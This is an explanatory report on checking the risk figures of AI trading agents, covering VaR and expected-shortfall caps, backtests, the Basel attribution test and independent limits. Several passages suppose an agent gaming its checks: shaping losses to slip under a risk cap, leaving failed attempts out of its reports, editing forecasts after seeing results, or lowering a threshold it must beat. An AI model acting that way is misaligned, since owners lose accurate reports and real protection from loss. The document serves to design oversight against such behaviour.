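A cap on VaR can lead an agent towards hidden risk even when every estimate is exact, because VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. Suppose an agent with an otherwise empty account sells a one-day contract for $10,000. The contract has a 0.9% chance of costing the agent $1 million and otherwise costs nothing.

Average profit = $10,000 − 0.009 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 a day

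One-day 99% VaR = −$10,000, which is a gain

One-day 97.5% expected shortfall = (0.9 × $990,000 − 1.6 × $10,000) ÷ 2.5 = $350,000

If the agent repeats the trade every day, it complies with any VaR cap but has about a 90% chance of losing the million at least once within a year.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational, risk-averse trader would do under a VaR cap. The trader can buy or sell any payoff but must keep the probability of finishing below a floor within a set limit, such as 1%. The best plan is to insure fully against moderate losses and leave the worst 1% of outcomes uninsured, because those are the most expensive to insure. The trader pays for the insurance partly by accepting larger losses in those worst outcomes. When the market has fallen so far that the account may or may not finish above the floor, the trader may also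 hold more stock than a trader with no cap would.

In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, a VaR cap makes the worst losses only 1% to 10% larger than they would be with no cap. But in many of the same examples, the worst losses under the VaR cap are two to ten times as large as those under a cap on expected losses. So the stronger objection to a VaR cap is that it gives little protection against disasters.

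The result also depends on the market model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the trader moves closer to insuring against all losses, which eases the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that traders who manage their VaR tend to make the market less volatile but sometimes raise the probability of extreme losses.

Expected shortfall would catch the $1 million contract, but Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that a limit on expected shortfall can also fail if the trader, instead of being risk-averse, hardly cares whether an extreme loss is large or enormous. An example is an employee who could lose a job but doesn't bear the bank's losses. An AI agent would have a similar incentive if its training score stopped falling once the account was empty.

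Such a trader can get around the limit by making the disaster rarer and bigger. A $1 million loss with a probability of 0.9% and a $90 million loss with a probability of 0.01% each add $360,000 to the 97.5% expected shortfall, before premiums. In the markets that Armstrong and Brigo study, the price of insurance per dollar of expected payout has no upper bound for the worst outcomes. The trader can therefore keep collecting larger premiums while staying within the limit, and does as well as with no limit.

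Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit based on a penalty that grows faster than the loss. If the penalty grew with the square of the loss, for example, the $90 million contract would score 90 times worse than the $1 million one. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the failure of expected shortfall to the fact that it only doubles when a position doubles. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) proposes a simpler fix, applying the VaR or expected shortfall limit continuously instead of once for the whole period. Software that already recalculates its risk all day can do this with little extra computation.

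These results are theorems about idealised traders, and none of the papers tests an AI agent. They do show that compliance with a VaR cap is weak evidence of safety when the agent knows the cap and is rewarded for something other than staying under it.

### Hedges that contain a bet

Some hedging agents learn their strategy from a simulated market and can learn to exploit its errors. In deep hedging, a neural network trades through many simulated price histories and adjusts its strategy to improve a score that weighs losses more heavily than gains. If the simulator has learned from ten years of rising stock prices, its simulated prices will tend to rise too. Buehler, Murray and colleagues explain in *Deep Hedging* (2021) that a network trained on it will learn that owning stocks and selling puts usually makes money.

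For one common score, exponential utility, and no trading costs, they show that the learned strategy splits exactly into two parts:

Learned strategy = true hedge + best strategy for an empty book

The second part is a bet on the drift, the average upward or downward movement of prices, and does not depend on what the agent is supposed to hedge. On the options book, the network might buy 60,000 shares where the neutral hedge is 51,150. The extra 8,850 shares are an $885,000 bet that the stock will rise, even if the agent labels the whole purchase a hedge. Based on the equation, a simple test for such a bet is to give the network an empty book and see whether it trades.

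Buehler and colleagues remove the drift before they train the hedge:

1. They train a network on an empty book to find the most attractive bet in the simulator.
2. They give less weight to the simulated histories in which that bet makes money and more to those in which it loses, until no strategy has a positive expected profit after costs.
3. They train the hedging network on the reweighted histories.

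They tried this on an option that pays a fixed amount if the price ends above the strike. When they shifted the simulated market slightly against the original network's bet, that network's results got much worse, while the drift-free network's results barely changed. They chose the shift to hurt the original network, so the comparison shows what can go wrong but not how often it would.

The choice of risk measure also affects whether a network hedges or speculates. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained networks to hedge a three-month call in a simulated market fitted to the S&P 500 index. When the network minimised its average loss over the worst 5% of cases, its positions closely followed the ordinary delta hedge, with a rank correlation of 0.97. When it minimised the average over the worst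 50%, the correlation was −0.27 and the network more or less stopped hedging. Its departures from the delta hedge earned $1.37 on average, on an option that cost $3.16, but carried a risk of very large losses. François and colleagues warn that removing the drift may not prevent all speculation of this kind.

Other learned hedges seem to be free of speculation. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) applied a similar test to a network that hedges with options and found no speculative component. A hedge can also depart from the Black–Scholes delta for a good reason. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026), networks that hedged a purchased call on real data usually sold less stock than the formula required. Volatility often rises when stocks fall, which supports the price of the call, so a smaller hedge can be sensible. The smaller hedge did badly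 when the stock and its volatility fell together.

Agents trained in a simulator without drift still inherit the simulator's other errors. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that these agents remained competitive with standard hedges on real data, but that weaknesses in the simulated market left them with residual risk.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy for a minimum-variance portfolio is to multiply its forecast volatility by 1 ÷ (1 − N/T), which needs no new data. In Shepard's tests on American stocks, this made forecasts for optimised portfolios nearly as accurate as those for random ones. But it corrects only the reported risk, and the account still holds a poor portfolio. The multiplier is also sensitive to fat tails. Shepard adjusts for them by replacing T with 2T ÷ (k − 1), where k is the kurtosis, a measure of tail thickness that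 equals 3 for a normal distribution. With 100 assets, 250 days of data and a kurtosis of 5, the adjustment reduces T to 125 and raises the multiplier from 1.67 to 5.

Testing the chosen portfolio on data that wasn't used to choose it needs no formula. With 125 days of such data and normal returns, the standard error of a volatility estimate is about 6%. But holding back data leaves the agent with less to choose from. If the owner of a 100-asset portfolio holds back half of the 250 days, the formula implies that the portfolio's true volatility rises from 1.29 to 2.24 times the best possible. It may be better to let the agent use all 250 days, then wait for new data to test the portfolio.

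Held-out data also become less reliable each time the agent sees the result and tries again, because the data become part of the search. *VST* (2026) reports the median performance of the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and warns that a holdout test does not remove the inflation caused by selecting them. For very large portfolios, Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2021), in *Is the empirical out-of-sample variance an informative risk measure*, show that even the variance measured on held-out data can mislead. They recommend measuring how far it exceeds the lowest attainable variance.

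Shrinkage reduces the errors before the agent can exploit them, by pulling each estimate towards a simple target such as the average. If half of the variation among the 100 VaR estimates were noise, the owner could move each one halfway to the average. An estimate of $27,300 would become $31,850. But shrinkage also makes a book that really is safer look riskier than it is. *Covariance Matrix Analysis for Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2024) compared several shrinkage methods on real returns. Most of them produced portfolios with lower variance on new data than the plain estimate did, but some did worse on the sets of 17, 30 and 49 industries. *Two is better than one* (2022) chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of the variance on new data.

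A second risk measure, like a second calculation, helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Under a normal distribution, expected shortfall adds little to VaR, because a volatility estimate that is 25% too low makes both figures 25% too low. A loss estimate for a specified crash would be more independent, because it doesn't use the estimated volatility, but it adds work and will sometimes block a sound trade. If the agent can see the second measure and optimise against it, that measure will eventually become as unreliable as the first.

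The owner can also count how many alternatives the agent tried and correct the best result for luck. In the example of the 100 books, this means adding 2.5 standard errors back to the lowest estimate. The count should come from the software that runs the tests, because an agent may leave out its failed attempts. Gençay built such a count into a system that searches for trading strategies and accepted a strategy only if it beat the result expected from luck. The system certified no strategy in 36 of 37 searches, while all 16 searches without the rule reported a strategy. On held-out data, no group of searches showed a profit distinguishable from zero.

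Adjusting for the raw number of attempts usually overcorrects, because an agent's attempts resemble one another. Gençay found that 100 attempts amounted to six to eight independent ones. With seven independent candidates, the expected bias in the lowest VaR estimate would be about 14%, instead of 25% with 100. An agent that can influence the threshold it has to beat can learn to lower that threshold.

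Counting an agent's attempts doesn't reveal whether it used future data. In the earlier of the two papers, Gençay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's prices, and it passed every statistical correction for the number of attempts. The owner has to prevent the agent from accessing later data.

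## Comparing predicted risk with actual gains and losses

If an agent's risk figure is too low, the account will eventually lose more than the figure allows, whatever caused the error. Comparing forecasts with results can therefore expose even selection bias, which an independent recalculation may miss. However, the comparison can take months to reveal a VaR that is 20% too low, although it reveals the missing multiplier on the first day.

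### Explaining one day's profit and loss

The fastest check takes yesterday's closing positions and today's market moves, predicts the day's gain or loss, and compares the prediction with the broker's figure. For options, four effects cover most of the result:

Predicted result = delta × price move + ½ × gamma × (price move)² + time decay + vega × change in volatility

Unexplained = broker's result − predicted result

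Suppose the stock rises by $1 the day after the agent sells the calls, while volatility stays at 20%. Based on the reported book, the price move should cost about $35, but the real book loses about $54,000 from it.

| Source of gain or loss | Reported book | Actual account |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | $0 | −$50,639 |
| Gamma | −$35 | −$3,454 |
| Time decay | +$55 | +$5,484 |
| Total | +$20 | −$48,609 |

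An owner who expected to earn $20 and lost $48,609 can see without statistics that something is wrong. Even if the stock doesn't move, the account earns about $5,480 from time decay, while the report implies $55. The account's result matches the report's only if the stock rises by about 11 cents. A check that tolerates differences of up to $1,000 would miss the error on roughly 1% of days.

This calculation should use the agent's own sensitivities, because the check tests them. The checker must get the actual result from the broker and then remove deposits and withdrawals.

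The check can also find risks that a correct hedge leaves open. If the book holds all 51,150 shares and the stock rises by $1 while the volatility implied by option prices rises from 20% to 21%, the account loses about $9,480. Gamma costs $3,450, time decay earns $5,480 and the rise in volatility costs $11,510. An agent whose risk model leaves out volatility would have predicted a gain of $2,030, leaving a loss of about $11,500 unexplained. A single loss of that size might come from a stale option price, but if a similar loss appears every time volatility rises, the model is missing a risk. Small unexplained amounts are worth adding up too, because $500 a day in the same direction comes to $126,000 a year.

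But the calculation takes the day's market moves as given, so an agent can explain every day's result to the dollar and still badly underestimate how often large moves happen.

### The Basel attribution test

Banks have a formal version of this check. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international standards for bank capital, requires it of every trading desk that wants to set its capital with the bank's own risk model. The chapter defines three daily results:

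- Actual profit and loss is what the desk made, including trades during the day but excluding fees and commissions.
- Hypothetical profit and loss is what yesterday's closing positions would have made if nobody had traded. The bank revalues them at today's prices with the pricing models behind its reported results.
- Risk-theoretical profit and loss is the day's result according to the risk model, using only the risks that the model includes.

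The attribution test compares the hypothetical and risk-theoretical results over the last 250 trading days. The two differ when the risk model leaves something out or values positions too crudely.

Two statistics measure the difference. For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best by each result and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the bank calculates the share of days on which each result was at or below a given dollar amount. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any dollar amount.

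| Zone | Spearman | KS | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | May use the internal model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | May use it, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Must use the regulator's standard formula |

Each day counts for 0.004 in the KS statistic, so a desk stays green with a gap of up to 22 days and turns red at 31.

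The two statistics detect different mistakes. The next table applies them to errors an agent could make, assuming normal returns and a long record.

| Error in the agent's risk model | Spearman | KS | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hedge, but no multiplier in the risk report | 1.00 | 0.68 | Red |
| No multiplier in the report or the hedge | 0.00 | 0.53 | Red |
| 100,000 shares owned, reported as sold short | −1.00 | 0.00 | Red |
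| 100,000 shares owned, reported as 80,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Green |

Spearman correlation doesn't measure the size of the results, so a model that divides every loss by 100 still gets a perfect score. The KS test doesn't account for which day each result fell on, so it can't distinguish a bought position from a sold one when gains and losses are symmetrical. The last row is more worrying, because a model that understates every gain and loss by 20% would usually be in the green zone.

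One rule in the chapter would also work well for agents. A bank may replace the market data in its risk model with the data used to calculate the hypothetical result, provided it documents the change, but it may not change the hypothetical result's data to match the model's. Similarly, a checker can correct the agent's inputs to match the broker's, but should never adjust the benchmark to match the agent.

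### Where the rules stand

Regulators are not sure enough of the attribution test to enforce it automatically. The UK's new rules on internal models start on 1 January 2028, and A&O Shearman's *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026* describes the provision that lets firms keep their existing models until then. *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation by the UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, proposes extending from one year to three the initial period in which a desk that fails the test does not automatically lose its model. Banks had complained that the statistics sometimes fail to separate good models from poor ones, and some singled out the Spearman correlation. The regulator would keep collecting both statistics before deciding whether to change the thresholds.

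American regulators proposed a similar three-year grace period in March 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). A desk that failed its backtests would still lose permission to use its model immediately. The proposal drops the Spearman test and keeps the KS test, according to *The Basel endgame* by the software vendor ActiveViam. The rules are not yet final. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

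The EU's rules apply from 1 January 2027, with a multiplier that offsets any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029, according to the banking lobby group AFME (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted to protect EU banks from competitors in places likely to start later. Bautzer's *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (2026) reports that this temporary relief has done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. The permanent reforms were still in preparation in early December, when Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026) described what the Commission was likely to change.

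These rules are for banks, but a retail customer could calculate both statistics from two columns of a spreadsheet.

### Counting exceptions

A VaR backtest compares how often losses exceed the forecast with how often they should. An exception is a day when the loss is larger than that day's VaR. At 99% confidence, an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

The Basel chapter adds two rules that are useful outside banks. A day with no VaR figure, or no profit-and-loss figure, counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by failing to report. Banks also count exceptions separately for actual and hypothetical losses and use the higher count.

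Kupiec's test, which the economist Paul Kupiec published in 1995, measures whether the count is too far from the expected number. For x exceptions in n days, when each day should have a probability p of being one:

Kupiec statistic = 2 × [x × ln(x ÷ np) + (n − x) × ln((n − x) ÷ (n − np))]

For eight exceptions in 250 days at p = 0.01:

2 × [8 × ln(8 ÷ 2.5) + 242 × ln(242 ÷ 247.5)] = 7.73

The usual cut-off is 3.84, which an accurate model's score should exceed about 5% of the time, so the test rejects this VaR. It rejects any count of seven or more, and also a count of zero, which scores 5.03, because a year without exceptions suggests that the VaR is too high. The 5% is only approximate with so few exceptions, and the test rejects an accurate model in about 9.5% of years, mostly years with no exceptions.

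Counting exceptions ignores when they happen. A model that reacts too slowly to a rise in volatility can have the right number of exceptions over the year, but all in one week. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the probability of an exception the day after another exception with the probability after a day without one.

Suppose a model has four exceptions in a year, all on successive days. Kupiec's statistic is 0.77, so the count is acceptable. But an exception followed three of the four exception days and only one of the 245 ordinary days. Christoffersen's statistic compares how well the data fit two separate probabilities and how well they fit a single one:

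Christoffersen statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with two probabilities − log-likelihood with one) = 23.5

The cut-off is again 3.84, so the test clearly rejects the model. If the four exceptions had been two days apart, the statistic would have been only 0.13, because the test compares only neighbouring days. An owner should probably also check the dates of the exceptions.

### Basel's zones and how much they detect

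The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sorts a bank's overall VaR model into three zones by its exceptions over 250 days: green for 0 to 4, amber for 5 to 9 and red for 10 or more. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why it didn't choose a single cut-off. Rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models, yet accept 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce the false rejections to 1.4% but would accept 37.5% of the models with 97% coverage.

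These probabilities are calculated from a model's true coverage. An account owner is more likely to ask how large a dollar error in VaR can go unnoticed. The table shows this for plain stock with normal, independent returns.

| 99% VaR | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Green | Amber | Red | No exceptions in the first 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% | 82% |
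| 10% too low | 4.5 | 52% | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| 20% too low | 7.8 | 11% | 63% | 26% | 53% |
| 25% too low | 10.1 | 2% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Half what it should be | 30.6 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 7% |

The VaR that is 20% too low lies 0.8 × 2.326 = 1.861 standard deviations below the mean instead of 2.326, so losses exceed it on 3.14% of days instead of 1%. Over 250 days, that makes about eight exceptions. The probability of no exceptions in 20 days is 0.9686²⁰, or about 53%, so a first month without exceptions is very weak evidence that the VaR is accurate.

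The agent that left out the multiplier would fail much sooner. The account would lose more than the reported $364 on about 46% of days, so there is about a 96% chance of an exception in the first week.

Backtests are worse at detecting an understated VaR for the correctly hedged options book than for plain stock. The book's loss grows with the square of the price move, so a larger loss needs only a slightly larger move. If we ignore time decay, a VaR that is 20% too low produces about 5.3 exceptions a year for the options book, compared with 7.8 for stock, and the chance of staying in the green zone is about 39% rather than 11%. A VaR that is half what it should be produces about 17 exceptions, compared with 31 for stock.

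Individual trading desks at banks face much looser limits than the bank as a whole. A desk can keep using its model if it has no more than 12 exceptions a year at 99% confidence and no more than 30 at 97.5%. A desk whose VaR is 20% too low would exceed the first limit in only about 5% of years and would almost never exceed the second. The owner of a single agent account would do better to use the stricter whole-bank zones.

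After an amber result, an owner could scale up the agent's VaR while looking for the cause, much as banks scale up their capital requirements. Banks multiply their modelled requirement by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 after five exceptions and by 2.00 after ten. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, raising that to 99% takes an increase in VaR of about 13%, which matches the step from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions imply 96% coverage and require an increase of about 33%, which matches the step from 1.50 to 2.00. The Committee warns that fat tails may require larger increases.

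### Losses too rare to count

A correct VaR can pass all of these tests and still leave out a rare but large loss. For example, if a variant of the earlier $1 million contract loses $1 million on 0.5% of days, at random, and breaks even on all others, its 99% VaR is zero.

Expected exceptions = 250 × 0.005 = 1.25 a year

Probability of four or fewer = 99.1%

Expected loss = 1.25 × $1,000,000 = $1.25 million a year

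The position stays in Basel's green zone in 99 years out of 100. In about 29% of years it has no exceptions, and Kupiec's test would then reject the VaR of zero for being too high. A longer test period doesn't help, because exceptions occur no more often than they should under a 99% VaR.

A checker has to find such positions by examining contract terms and asking what the worst payoff would be.

### Can expected shortfall be backtested?

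This position's expected shortfall at 97.5% confidence would be $200,000, because the $1 million loss occurs on a fifth of the worst 2.5% of days. Expected shortfall is harder to test than VaR because a single day's result shows whether the loss exceeded a threshold, but not the average of losses beyond it.

In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule reliably gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports its true value. Such rules do exist for some other measures. Squared error works for the mean, and a rule that penalises losses above and below the forecast at different rates works for VaR. Some people in finance concluded from Gneiting's result that nobody could backtest expected shortfall.

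Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that this conclusion was wrong. A scoring rule is necessary for ranking two forecasters, but testing one forecast requires only a statistic whose value is known when the forecast is right. One of theirs, rearranged so that a correct forecast averages 1, is:

Score = sum of (loss ÷ expected shortfall) over days when the loss exceeds the 97.5% VaR ÷ (250 × 0.025)

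When calculated over 250 days of normally distributed returns, this score has a standard deviation of about 0.4 from chance alone. It averages about 2.5 if VaR and expected shortfall are both 20% too low. A cut-off of 1.7 would wrongly reject about 5% of accurate models and detect roughly 90% of models that understate both measures by 20%.

Counting exceptions to the 97.5% VaR, with a similar false alarm rate, would catch about 87%. So under normal returns, most of the benefit comes from looking at 2.5% of days instead of 1%. The score is more useful when the tail is fatter than the model assumes. If the VaR is right but the losses beyond it average twice the forecast, the count looks as expected while the score rises to about 2.

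In 2016 Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel resolved much of the argument about ranking by showing that a scoring rule exists for VaR and expected shortfall when a forecaster reports both. On the narrower question of whether expected shortfall is testable, Acerbi and Székely have the better case, because a forecast of it can fail a test. But the test needs a VaR to select the days and an assumption about the tail to set the cut-off, and an error in either can change the result.

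The test also needs large losses to have occurred. Suppose the agent reports an expected shortfall of $100,000 for the $1 million position, half the true figure. A year with one large loss scores 1.6, under the cut-off of 1.7, and a year with none scores zero. The false figure would therefore pass in about 64% of years.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision bases capital on expected shortfall but avoids the problem of backtesting it by backtesting VaR instead, testing desks at both 97.5% and 99%. An owner can do the same by requiring the agent to record VaR at both levels next to any expected shortfall it reports.

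### Agents that trade all day

VaR usually describes a fixed set of positions, but an agent may trade dozens of times before the close. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision discusses the same difficulty for human traders. Trading during the day can push actual losses above VaR even when the calculation was right, and steady fee income can hide errors in it. Banks must therefore test VaR against hypothetical results as well as actual ones.

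Suppose an agent buys 100,000 shares at $100 every morning and sells them before the close. Its end-of-day VaR is correctly zero, and so is its hypothetical profit and loss. If half of the stock's daily variance occurs while the agent holds the shares, its actual profit and loss has a standard deviation of about $89,000 a day. Over a year, a backtest using hypothetical profit and loss shows no exceptions, but one using actual profit and loss shows about 125, because any loss exceeds a VaR of zero.

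Comparing the two counts helps to identify the cause of exceptions. Too many exceptions in the hypothetical results suggest a fault in the risk calculation, while too many only in the actual results suggest that the agent takes on and removes risk within the day. An agent that cuts losing positions quickly may have few actual exceptions even though its VaR was too low for the positions it held at the close.

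One solution is to forecast more often. If the agent records a VaR for each hour of the 6.5-hour American trading day, 20 days provide 130 forecasts instead of 20. If returns are independent and normal, the chance that a VaR 20% too low produces no exceptions over those 20 days falls from 53% to about 2%. Real hourly returns are not independent and have fatter tails than daily ones, so the gain is probably smaller. An hourly test also leaves out overnight price moves, and an overnight takeover bid could cost the hedged options book $271,000.

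The forecasts should go into a record that the agent can't edit, before the period they cover begins. Otherwise the agent could replace a forecast after seeing the result.

### A record that starts again with each update

Past exceptions are evidence about the current agent only if it still calculates risk in the same way. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) treats model updates as a form of drift because a new version may draw different conclusions from the same information. The effect of an update on a backtest is easy to calculate.

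Suppose the owner's agent gets a new model every 60 trading days, about once a quarter, and the count of exceptions restarts each time. A rule that rejects a VaR after three exceptions would wrongly reject an accurate version about 2% of the time and would catch a version whose VaR is 20% too low only 29% of the time. Combining quarters gives a longer record, but it mixes results from several models, so an accurate old version can make a faulty new one harder to detect.

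It helps if a fixed pricing library calculates the risk instead of the AI model. If the library takes its positions from the broker and its volatility from a fixed procedure, its record of predicted against actual gains and losses still partly applies after the model is updated. It doesn't fully apply because the new model may choose different positions, including ones that the library handles badly.

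Good trading results can't substitute for a long record of forecasts. Dixon tested an agent that used an OpenAI model to estimate the state of the economy and then chose among nine stocks and funds. Of the six strategies he compared, the agent had the highest return per unit of volatility and the smallest maximum drawdown, 7.8%. But its estimates of the economy were poor. On average, it gave a 55% probability to the state labelled "crisis", which occurred 33% of the time, and a 13.6% probability to "recession", which never occurred.

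An exaggerated fear of crisis may have helped to keep the drawdown small. An agent with the opposite bias could also have shown good results until a crisis came. Dixon's frequencies are rough. He assigned the states afterwards from the returns that followed, and the frequencies are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that they come from only 18 monthly observations. His case for testing an agent's forecasts separately from its decisions doesn't depend on those numbers. For risk, it means the checker should score the VaR forecasts even when the account is making money.

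### Replaying frozen positions

A checker can avoid some of the wait by holding the current positions fixed and testing them against past market data. The agent, or its new version, calculates a VaR for each past day using only data available before that day. The checker then revalues the fixed positions using the price moves that followed and counts the exceptions. This takes minutes and tests the model in use now.

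The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision similarly allows banks to backtest hypothetical portfolios to show that individual risk factors behave realistically. The Committee notes that this works well when the bank chooses the portfolio to highlight particular products. An owner could add a few hypothetical portfolios of this kind, such as one that loses money only when volatility rises.

Replaying the broker's positions for the options book through 250 days like those in the earlier calculations would give about 116 exceptions to the reported VaR of $364. A longer replay can find smaller errors. If the correctly hedged book's VaR is 20% too low, 2,500 past days should give about 53 exceptions instead of 25. Chance would move an accurate model's count by only about five either way.

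Volatility changes in real markets, so the checker has to decide whether to use past returns as they were or rescale them to today's volatility. Unscaled returns from a crisis will produce many exceptions even if the VaR is right for a calm market. Rescaling avoids this but leaves out the possibility that volatility will rise. Running the test both ways lets the checker distinguish an error in the calculation from the risk of higher volatility. The checker also has to keep the options' time to expiry the same on every replayed day, or the test will measure a series of different positions.

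A replay can easily become circular. If the agent calculates 99% historical VaR from 250 days of data and the checker counts exceptions over the same 250 days, it will find two or three, however bad the forecast is for tomorrow. The replay also omits any loss that did not happen in the chosen period.

Freezing the positions also removes the agent's trading from the test. The owner could instead have the agent trade on historical market data, but its AI model may have learned from its training data how those markets turned out. A fair test of its trading decisions requires market data from after the training data ended, and for a new model there may be only a few weeks of it.

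## Position and loss limits that do not depend on the agent's figures

A backtest reveals a faulty risk calculation only after the account has traded on it. A limit outside the agent can block the trade beforehand, but not if it relies on the faulty figure, as a cap on the agent's reported VaR would. A broker or a separate program can calculate order size, gross notional, leverage, loss under a fixed price shock and cumulative loss from the broker's records, so limits on these don't have to use the agent's figures.

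### A VaR limit and a wrong VaR

Suppose the owner of the options book caps one-day VaR at $50,000. The agent that left out the multiplier reports a VaR of about $360, so its sale of 1,000 calls appears to be within the cap, although the account's real VaR is about $178,000. By its own figures, the agent could sell 137 times as many calls and still comply.

Computing the VaR from the broker's positions, outside the agent, would block this sale. But even a correct VaR can leave out large losses. The correctly hedged book passes the $50,000 limit, although it would lose about $750,000 if the stock jumped 20%. A firm can also get back under a VaR limit by changing the VaR model, as JPMorgan did with its "London Whale" portfolio in 2012.

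### Five limits on the options book

| Limit | Data it needs | Who can compute it | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | The order itself | The broker, or a program that forwards the agent's orders | A large position built from small orders |
| Gross notional | Positions, prices and contract terms | The broker or a separate program | Differences in volatility between assets |
| Leverage | The same, plus the account's equity | The broker or a separate program | Differences in volatility, and concentration in one asset |
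| Loss under a fixed price shock | Positions, prices, contract terms and usually a pricing formula | A separate program or a firm's risk staff | Any shock that nobody specified |
| Cumulative loss | Account value, deposits and withdrawals | The broker or a separate program | Sudden losses, and risks that have not yet cost anything |

Suppose the account has $3 million of equity (its value minus what it owes). The next table applies some possible limits to the book.

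| Limit | Agent's figures | Actual account | Correctly hedged book |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR: $50,000 | $364 | $178,100 | $36,400 |
| Order size: 100 option contracts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gross notional: $2 million | $151,200 | $10.1 million | $15.1 million |
| Leverage: 2 | 0.05 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Loss if the stock moves 20% either way: $300,000 | $7,900 | $1.76 million | $793,000 |

Only the order-size limit works on the agent's own figures, because the order is for 1,000 contracts whether or not the agent applies the multiplier. The limit has to be set in contracts, since a cap of 5,000 "units" meant as shares would allow the sale. It also has to apply to a running total, because the agent could sell 100 contracts ten times. No maximum would catch the agent's other mistake, buying too few shares for the hedge.

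**Gross notional** is the total market value of the assets behind every position, whether bought or sold. Under the exchange's contract terms, each call contract counts as $10,000, so a $2 million limit allows 200 contracts and blocks the sale of 1,000. The order checks in Luo and colleagues' simulator also verified each contract's multiplier.

A notional limit that omits the multiplier could be worse than no limit. It would count the 1,000 calls as $100,000 and allow them, but count a correct hedge of 51,150 shares as $5.1 million and block it, leaving the calls unhedged. Even when notional is calculated correctly, hedging uses up more of the limit, because the hedge raises gross notional from $10 million to $15.1 million. Separate caps for options and shares avoid this. Notional also overstates the risk of bought options. A buyer of the same 1,000 calls has $10 million of notional but can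 lose only the $230,300 premium.

**Leverage** is gross notional divided by equity. A leverage limit scales with the account, but it still counts $2 million of short-term government bonds the same as $2 million of cryptocurrency.

**A price-shock limit** needs almost no estimation. If the stock jumps from $100 to $120, a call with a strike of $100 is worth at least $20, whatever the volatility.

Loss on the calls = 100,000 × ($20 − $2.303) ≈ $1,769,700

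Loss with 512 shares = $1,769,700 − 512 × $20 ≈ $1.76 million

Loss with the correct hedge = $1,769,700 − 51,150 × $20 ≈ $0.75 million

The correctly hedged book loses slightly more in a 20% fall, $793,000, because the shares lose more than the whole premium. So a delta-neutral book can need a limit too. Unlike a gross notional limit, a $300,000 limit of this kind allows more contracts if they are hedged, about 378 correctly hedged contracts compared with 169 unhedged ones.

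Its weakness is the choice of shocks. A takeover bid that lifted the stock by 40% would cost the hedged book $1.72 million. A price shock also leaves out any loss from a rise in volatility. The shocks have to move each asset separately, too. An agent that owns $5 million of one stock and is short $5 million of another loses nothing if both rise by 20%, but loses $2 million if the first falls by 20% and the second rises by 20%.

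**A cumulative-loss limit** uses actual results, so it can catch an error that nobody anticipated. If the owner stops the agent after a loss of $150,000 in a day, the actual account reaches that limit when the stock has risen by about $2.50. But if the stock opens 20% higher after an overnight announcement, the account has already lost $1.76 million, nearly twelve times the limit. A daily limit also allows a loss of $140,000 every day for two weeks, so the owner needs a second limit on the total fall from the account's peak. The earlier contract, which loses $1 million on 0.5% of days, would not have triggered either limit until it had lost the first million.

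### Merrill Lynch's limits

A limit based on the right data is still useless if it is too high. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay a $12.5 million penalty over such limits, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of normal trading, in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Some other strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

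The SEC found that Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In two of them, a share price fell by 99% and recovered within seconds. One of these was the share price of Qualys, a software company, which fell after Merrill used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* on the legal blog SEC Actions. In another case, a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds.

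A 50,000-share cap would have stopped both orders. But the Tyco customer did want 200,000 shares, so a useful cap has to distinguish an order for immediate execution from one that an algorithm will fill gradually.

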